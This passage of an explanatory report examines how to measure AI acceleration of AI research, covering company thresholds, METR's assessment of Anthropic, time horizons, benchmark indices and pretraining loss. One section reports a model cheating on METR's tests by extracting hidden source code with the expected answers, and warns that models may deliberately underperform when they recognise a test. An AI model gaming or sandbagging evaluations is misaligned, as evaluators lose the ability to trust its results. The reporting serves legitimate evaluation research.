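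Level 5 doesn't exclude people, either. They can still set the objectives, protect the tests, control access to resources and veto releases.

### The companies' thresholds and targets

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be that each new generation of models consistently takes a fifth as long as equivalent progress took in 2024.

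A model reaches Anthropic's research threshold if it could replace the company's entire staff of research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. Cotra explains that the second condition requires overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it can fully automate a team that works on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost.

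In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI was aiming for an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Those job titles are easy to understand, but as with "PhD-level", nobody can check whether a system has earned them without a set of tasks and a judge.

The table shows roughly where the sequences correspond. "No match" marks a stage that a sequence leaves out or can't identify.

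| Stage | Greenblatt | AI Futures Project | Chinese researchers | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI greatly helps researchers | 3x AIs | No match | Often Level 1 or 2 | OpenAI's High |
| AI doubles the pace of progress | Between 3x and 10x AIs, on his formula | No match | No match | Anthropic's second route |
| AI can do all the coding | No match | Superhuman coder | No match | No match |
| AI can do all AI research | No match; probably below TEDAI | Superhuman AI researcher | No match; Level 5 concerns control | OpenAI's Critical; Anthropic's first route; Google DeepMind's, for one team |
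| AI is vastly better than people at AI research | No match | Superintelligent AI researcher | No match | No match |
| AI beats top experts at nearly all remote work | TEDAI | No match | No match | No match |
| AI is far better than people at nearly everything | Very generally superhuman AIs | Artificial superintelligence | No match | No match |

The order of the rows is also uncertain. A company could double its pace before or after AI takes over all the coding, and AI could become vastly better than people at research before or after it matches experts in every other field.

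The most practical mismatch is between Anthropic, whose threshold includes a doubling of progress, and OpenAI, whose sign of Critical is a fivefold speed-up. A company whose progress had tripled because of AI would be past Anthropic's doubling but well short of OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. Anthropic's second route has the advantage of giving a warning before AI can replace anybody entirely. METR had criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for missing the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

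### What Anthropic has reported

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives several measures of automation at the company. By May 2026, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

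Producing eight times as much code, however, is not the same as coding eight times faster. The researcher in the worked example codes ten times faster but produces only 1.56 times as much code, because every project still needs its other 60 hours. An eightfold rise in code means that research has sped up a great deal, that people have moved to work that needs more code, or that the code has become longer or less valuable. Thomas Kwa (2026), of METR, assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before. He found that every standard economic model he considered implied that researchers' output had more than doubled, though some of his colleagues disagree.

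In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 research staff how much they produced with its model Mythos Preview compared with using no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and self-reports like these can be wrong. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

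Respondents can also mean different things by a speed-up. METR distinguishes how much faster people finish tasks from how much more value they produce, because people are tempted to use AI for tasks that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a real fourfold gain would be reason to expect advanced AI much sooner. It recommends surveying staff who understand the different meanings of the question.

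Three of Anthropic's tests show which parts of research Claude can do:

- **Carrying out a fixed task:** Claude had to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.
- **Running a project:** Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.
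- **Choosing the next step:** Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude what to do next. A separate Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the person's 64% of the time. In 127 other cases where the person had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Claude is therefore much stronger at carrying out research than at directing it. Anthropic agrees that large gaps in judgement remain, but argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so much of the work can speed up before AI has good research taste. Reviewing all the new code has already become a bottleneck for Anthropic's staff, an example of Amdahl's law.

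### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published outside evidence on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after Anthropic invited it to examine the company's internal data. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is a non-profit funded by donations and does not accept payment for such work, although developers give it access and free tokens.

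Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use. Their main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

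Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year brings nearly two years of progress at the old rate. METR judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The public result depends a good deal on how METR analysed the scores. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The index covers tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models increasingly get nearly everything right on the index's benchmarks, so it is unclear how the index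 relates to messier work.

An outsider without access to unreleased models also could not have dated the milestone properly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who sees only Anthropic's public models could argue that Mythos was a one-off jump with no lasting change in pace. Adding the latest internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

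METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

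Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public benchmark analysis alone is compatible with almost no acceleration or with nearly a tripling, so confidence in "about twice" depends largely on trusting METR's judgement. The 80% figure is even harder to check because Anthropic also redacted the reasons for crediting AI, according to Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted version.

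METR disclosed several facts that bear on that trust. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

A threshold at exactly two is awkward when the estimates are this uncertain. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was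 low, but said they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold already. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is unimportant, so a company would do better to act on the range than to wait for the central estimate to reach two. In early November Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, going by METR's assessment, thought the company seemed to have crossed it already.

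### Did AI cause the acceleration?

Another possible explanation for the jump is a change in training methods. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's page of short posts started in 2024, points to an earlier acceleration in mid-to-late 2024, when the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast. Developers had begun using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. Epoch AI also found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four capability measures it studied, and thought reasoning models were the cause.

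The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company's pace of progress roughly doubled once, so the industry's did not double twice. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents weren't good enough in 2024. On this view, Anthropic's acceleration came from reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's had about a year earlier. METR's estimate was lower, at 1.4, when it included other developers, which seems to fit because some of them had already sped up during the earlier period.

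A new training method could move a company onto a steeper line and leave it there, whereas growing help from AI might make the line curve upwards. As nostalgebraist notes, progress looks roughly straight on either side of each break, though Anthropic's data are sparse and noisy. But Cotra's point about easy ideas running out weakens this test, because AI might have to help more and more just to keep the line straight. Both explanations could also be partly true. Reinforcement learning may have started the acceleration, and AI assistance may now be sustaining it. METR's view is close to this, and the public data can't rule it out.

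Another explanation, from Tadepalli, is that Anthropic's researchers had more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* computing power as the cause, but research computing power is a separate input. A company whose researchers become three times faster has a strong incentive to give them three times as many experiments to run. On the formula above, tripling labour alone speeds up software progress about 1.8 times, while tripling both inputs triples it. Tadepalli estimates that this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives, whereas METR had access to internal data, so the estimate is more a reason to doubt the 80% figure than a replacement for it. If the company bought the extra computing power only because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was also an indirect cause of that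 part of the acceleration.

METR's evidence on public models is also becoming harder to interpret. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

### Where recursive self-improvement begins

Every frontier developer now uses AI to build AI, so "recursive self-improvement" needs a narrower meaning if it is to mark a milestone. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a security policy non-profit, asks how to distinguish it from routine AI development and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. It makes sense to ask about configurations because the same model could be an assistant in one company and run most of the research in another.

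The idea dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces later definitions. Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's definition, a system must improve its ability to improve, not just its performance on tasks. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, can rewrite any part of its own code once it proves that the change is beneficial.

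In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), recursive improvement can involve people, AI agents, automated tests and computing infrastructure together, as long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Like other modern definitions, this one does not require a single program to rewrite itself. The paper calls recursive self-improvement *autonomous* only when AI systems do much of the work of generating, testing and implementing successive improvements, with limited human direction.

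Three hypothetical cases show the difference. In the first, a model writes most of the code for its successor, which is better at chemistry but no better at AI research. This is ordinary AI-assisted development, however much of the code the model wrote. In the second, the successor is better at AI research and helps people build the next model sooner, and that model is better still. The process is now recursive, but people are directing it. In the third, the recursive process is autonomous, because AI systems choose the experiments, run them and build each new generation, while people mostly supply resources and check the results.

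If METR is right about the cause of the acceleration, Anthropic looks most like the second case. Yet Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and wrote in June that it had not yet reached that point. Two people could therefore read METR's findings, agree on what is happening inside Anthropic, and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

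Better measurements would help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how computing power is allocated. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures. But in the first case above, AI's share of the work could rise to 95% without any recursion. To recognise the second case, evaluators would also need to know whether each generation of models makes the next one arrive sooner, after allowing for extra computing power and staff.

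## Can task length or a combined benchmark score mark the levels?

Measuring how much AI speeds up research requires a company's private data, but outsiders can measure two other quantities by testing the models. METR's time horizon rates a model by the length of task it can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Either could provide numbered levels for every developer's models, but both have become less reliable as the best models become too capable for the tests they rely on.

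### Measuring difficulty in human time

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, suggested in 2023 defining AGI relative to a length of time. On his definition, a system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each one. For example, a one-month AGI would beat most experts at most tasks when they have a month for each.

METR applied a similar idea to a much narrower set of tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Testers hire professionals with about five years' relevant experience, time them on each task, and take the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI system attempts the same tasks, six times each. The testers fit a curve relating its chance of success to task length, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve falls to a stated success rate, usually 50%.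 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the AI works, which is typically several times less than a person would need.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give METR's original formula:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes. A higher α means a more capable system, and β measures how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles. Suppose a system has α = 4.2 and β = 0.6. At 50% success the left side is zero, so log₂(*t*) = 4.2 / 0.6 = 7, and the horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. At 80% the left side is log(4), or about 1.39, and the horizon is about 26 minutes. The system would succeed on an eight-hour task about 24% of the time.

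Real models show a similar drop. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, less than a fifth as long. On tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its chance of success was not 50% on every task.

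### How far the horizon has moved

GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR found in its first paper that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It later estimated a doubling time of just over four months for models since 2023.

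The 12-hour figure has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a government had set a threshold at 40 hours, roughly a working week, nobody could have said whether Opus 4.6 had crossed it. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein stressing how noisy the figure is. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

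METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it passes, but it has few long ones. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The larger set still had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that only five of the 31 long tasks have measured human times. The others mostly rely on estimates.

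Measuring how long people take to complete tasks is expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. At $150 an hour, the rate METR paid programmers in its early-2025 trial, wages would come to $480,000, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

Errors in the human task times affect METR's estimates of models' time horizons much more than its estimate of how fast those horizons double. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's timings had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people. An error that stretches every task's time by the same factor shifts all the horizons together without changing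 the slope of the trend. The chart is therefore better evidence about the pace of progress than about whether a particular model has passed a given threshold.

Equal steps on the chart may not be equal steps in ability, either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI and found that difficulty barely rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On a scale with a new level at every tenfold increase, models would have gained one level with very little improvement in ability.

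### What the hours leave out

A 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks doesn't make a model a "12-hour AGI" in Ngo's sense, since the tasks are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, but with different horizon lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They have a clear goal and automatic scoring, and they need little background knowledge. METR rates each task on 16 sources of messiness. The average score is 3.2 and no task scores above 8, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The human times come from people new to the project, so a "two-hour task" is closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for somebody who knows the code.

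Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated models' METR horizons from their ECI scores and compared them with the horizons OpenAI and Google report for work inside the companies. At 80% success, his estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

I would expect those ratios to overstate the gap somewhat.

They rely on extrapolating METR's chart, and some real tasks may be impossible as set, which would limit any model's success rate. But a gap of that size is within the range METR expects between different kinds of work.

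### Joining many benchmarks into one score

The ECI does not depend on one set of tasks. No single benchmark covers the whole history of AI models, because old benchmarks become too easy for new models and new ones are too hard for old models. Epoch AI links the benchmarks through models that have been tested on more than one.

Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 88% on it. B also scores 50% on a hard benchmark, where model C scores 88%. If success follows the same S-shaped curve as in METR's formula, moving from 50% to 88% takes about two units of ability. B is then about two units above A, and C is about four units above A, even though A and C were never scored on the same benchmark. The real index compares many models and benchmarks at once, and also estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones.

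The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so a point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Nguyen and Fithian note that the ECI can combine many benchmarks because it isn't tied to an outside quantity such as human time, but that this makes its scores harder to interpret. A ten-point gain doesn't correspond to a fixed number of hours of work, and whether it is as big an advance at 160 as at 130 depends on the assumed curve.

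Scores rose by roughly 17 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and GPT-5, released about 14 months later. They then rose by roughly 15 points a year to GPT-6 Astra, which came out 13 months after GPT-5 and scored 166, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That is a fairly steady pace after the acceleration of 2024, though three models are a crude basis for a trend. Epoch AI also cautions that the measures on which it found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which suits reinforcement learning, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

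A combined score can also hide which model is better at a particular kind of work. Astra scores 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but on software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. If the limit were 165, only Astra would exceed it on the overall index, and only Fable 5.1 would exceed it on the software version. A government worried about automated AI research might reasonably care more about the software score.

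High scores do not guarantee good work, either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

### Who can do the measuring

The main advantage of both scales is that outsiders can compute them for rival companies' models. METR has measured models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and others, and a competitor can dispute the results without having to trust another company's private figures.

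This independence has limits. An evaluation usually takes METR at least one to two weeks, and it has skipped some notable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. To evaluate a model before release, METR also needs the developer's cooperation. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's June 2026 summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. Unlike pretraining loss, neither scale gives a result until a model can attempt the tests.

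### Models that cheat or hold back

When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, which it detected more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR thinks the prompts in a harness can influence how often models cheat, so the result, like Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, depends partly on the test conditions.

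A model that recognises a test could also deliberately underperform. In its February 2026 progress report, METR warned that capable models may moderate their performance, and said it had improved the automated monitors it uses to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance. Because cheating raises a score and underperformance lowers it, a tester who suspects both cannot correct for them by adding a safety margin in one direction.

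On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to METR's tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

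These results help explain why Kinniment and colleagues say that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure. Few of the tasks that a computer can mark are still hard for models, and the tasks that models still fail often need an expert's opinion. Expert opinion is slow to collect and easier for a company to dispute than a computer's mark.

Outside testers may also come to depend more on the developers. In September 2026 METR judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. A rival company could not reproduce the part that came from Anthropic, though this may well have been the best evidence available.

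### The ceiling and the floor

Even an accurate score may describe only what a model can do at its best. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. For each group, the researchers calculated a model's ceiling, the chance that it would get at least one of 16 attempts right (four at each variant), and its floor, the chance that it would get all 16 right.

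| Model | One attempt | At least one of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

These models have nearly identical ceilings, but the best model's floor is about five times as high as the worst's. Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than seven percentage points on a single attempt, but by 29 when all 16 attempts must be right.

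Some of the failures are systematic. If all of them were random slips, a model with 97.8% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time, far below Astra's 92.4%. On average, about half of a model's shortfall comes from questions it got wrong on all six sampled attempts, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

The benchmark probably makes models look less reliable than they are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. People got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' single-attempt scores. But each person answered each question only once, so nobody knows how often a person would get the same question right in all 16 attempts.

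Whether a shared scale should use a model's ceiling or its floor depends on what the level is for. Someone using a model to find a software flaw can try many times and needs only one success, so a danger threshold should be based on performance near the ceiling. A company that lets a model run its payroll unsupervised needs to know the floor. A model could pass the danger threshold and still be too unreliable to run payroll.

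A model can fail tasks shorter than its 50% time horizon and complete tasks longer than it. Publishing the 80% horizon as well helps, but an 80% success rate is still far too low for much unsupervised work. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Broken tasks would also matter more at that threshold. If one task in 50 had a faulty answer key, even a perfect system would score only 98% and could not reach a level that required 99%.

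## Could pretraining loss serve as a common limit?

Pretraining loss can still measure progress after benchmarks and timed tasks become too easy, because a model almost always has room to predict text a little better. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing a limit for all frontier developers on it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied twelve days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is a useful measurement but has serious drawbacks as a limit. Both published figures that AI companies normally keep secret.

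### What Pachocki proposed

Pachocki thinks the techniques modern AI uses for particular skills mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. He calls such a model a compressor, since predicting data well and compressing it well are mathematically equivalent. The idea is plausible because some text is hard to predict without understanding it. For example, it is easier to guess the next line of a program if you know what the program does.

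He also prefers loss to benchmarks because OpenAI has used it for years, as Cornelißen explains in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the company has tracked it privately since at least 2019. For models from GPT-3.5 onwards, OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The measure also works the same way whether people or AI systems do the research.

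Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit "based on perplexity and other measurements", stay below it until they reached the safety milestone, and then set the next limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He also wants developers to agree on how to test these models, and how to look for holes in the arguments that they are safe, by the time anyone first uses them.

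Pachocki's urgency comes from results in mathematics. Cornelißen says that soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks AI research could see a similar "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" as soon as 2027 (quoted in overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). He doubts that work on alignment and monitoring could keep up.

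### How to calculate log-perplexity

Pachocki's figures are logarithms of perplexity, which researchers also call cross-entropy loss. A model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The tester looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results over the whole text:

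L = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens the model predicts, and each *p* is the probability it gave to the correct token. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model, given the preceding words, assigns a probability of 0.1 to "really", 0.5 to "like" and 0.05 to "chocolate". The negative logarithms are about 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00. Their average, the log-perplexity, is about 2.0, and the perplexity is about 7.4. The model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens each time. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of zero.

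The table lists the loss values in Pachocki's post and the capabilities he links to them. The third column converts each loss into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning in writing |
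| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative capabilities, which he can't name |

These small differences add up over a long text. If all the models split text the same way, a million tokens of OpenAI's code would compress to about 179 kilobytes using GPT-3.5's predictions and about 137 kilobytes using the newer model's.

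The last row is an extrapolation from recent progress. Pachocki doesn't know what the new capabilities will be, and thinks developers may not be testing for them today. The earlier rows are also weaker evidence than they seem, because he matched capabilities to loss values after seeing both. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, collects this and other reactions. It is much less clear how a government would prepare for a model with a loss of 0.69 than for one that breaks into hardened networks.

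Pachocki admits that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Some tokens, such as a name that a programmer chose arbitrarily, are impossible to predict reliably, so even a perfect model would have some loss. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss if this minimum is 0.60, but only about a sixth if it is 0.30. Equal reductions in loss could therefore correspond to very different gains in capability, particularly near the minimum.

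A lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct answers. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 0.55 in each of ten predictions. Its most probable token is always right, and its loss is about 0.60. Another model gives the right token 0.95 eight times but only 0.40 twice, when it gives a wrong token a higher probability. Its loss is much lower, about 0.22, although it is right only 80% of the time. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, analyses this problem mathematically and finds that a more confident model must also become correspondingly more accurate for perplexity to favour it. This is a good reason not to choose between two similar models on loss alone. It is a weaker objection to using loss to track large changes over several years, where Raschka finds that it still follows perceived real-world performance remarkably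 well.

### Why two companies' numbers don't compare

Log-perplexity is an average per token, and OpenAI and Anthropic split text into tokens differently. David Manheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word. Each token then covers less text and is usually easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would appear closer to any fixed limit than equally good models from OpenAI.

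Suppose two companies test their models on the same 1,000-byte passage of code, where a byte is roughly one character. Company A splits it into 250 tokens and company B into 400. The models are equally good, in that both give the whole passage the same probability, so each has a total loss of 200. Company A reports a loss per token of 200 / 250 = 0.80, and company B reports 200 / 400 = 0.50. With a common lower limit of 0.70, company B would have to stop and company A could continue.

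Dividing by bytes removes the discrepancy, since both companies get 200 / 1,000 = 0.20. Per-token loss can also make a worse model look better. If company B's model had a total loss of 240, its loss per token would be 0.60, still lower than company A's 0.80, but its loss per byte would be 0.24, higher than company A's 0.20.

A developer can lower its model's perplexity just by changing the size of the vocabulary, which *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, a set of technical notes, lists among the measure's weaknesses. OpenAI moved to a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for the change. The new vocabulary is larger, so it probably splits code into fewer tokens, each harder to predict. If OpenAI made no correction, GPT-4o improved on GPT-4 by more than the chart shows.

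Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI quickly answered Manheim's objection. They said that the company wasn't making a specific proposal yet and that adjusting for tokenizers wasn't hard. They are right about the adjustment, but Manheim's main complaint was that a company acting in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why a common rule would be unfair to them. That seems a little harsh, since Pachocki had already listed comparability as a problem.

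The harder part is finding a text that every company can use. Each company now tests on its own code, and a repetitive codebase is easier to predict than a varied one, whatever unit the loss is averaged over. OpenAI is unlikely to give Anthropic its internal code. If it did, the code could end up in training data, and a model that had memorised it would get a very low loss. A neutral organisation could commission new text and keep it secret, but it would still have to decide how much should be code, mathematics or ordinary prose. A company that trains mostly on code would look more advanced on a test made of code.

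### Why did OpenAI's loss suddenly fall?

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of the 13 models on OpenAI's chart. It fits two straight lines to the loss, with a break in February 2026, and leaves out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one.

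The multiple depends on how one fits the trend, and METR now gives a range of roughly four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss also did not fall steadily during the slow period. It fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but, as Mowshowitz notes, differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so the "seven times faster" figure is mostly a comparison with a period when loss barely changed.

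OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data, and the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. A small test set is less of a problem when every model predicts the same text, because an unusually hard passage raises the loss of all of them. It would be more worrying if newer models had trained on material that closely resembled the test, since their loss could fall without a comparable gain in general ability.

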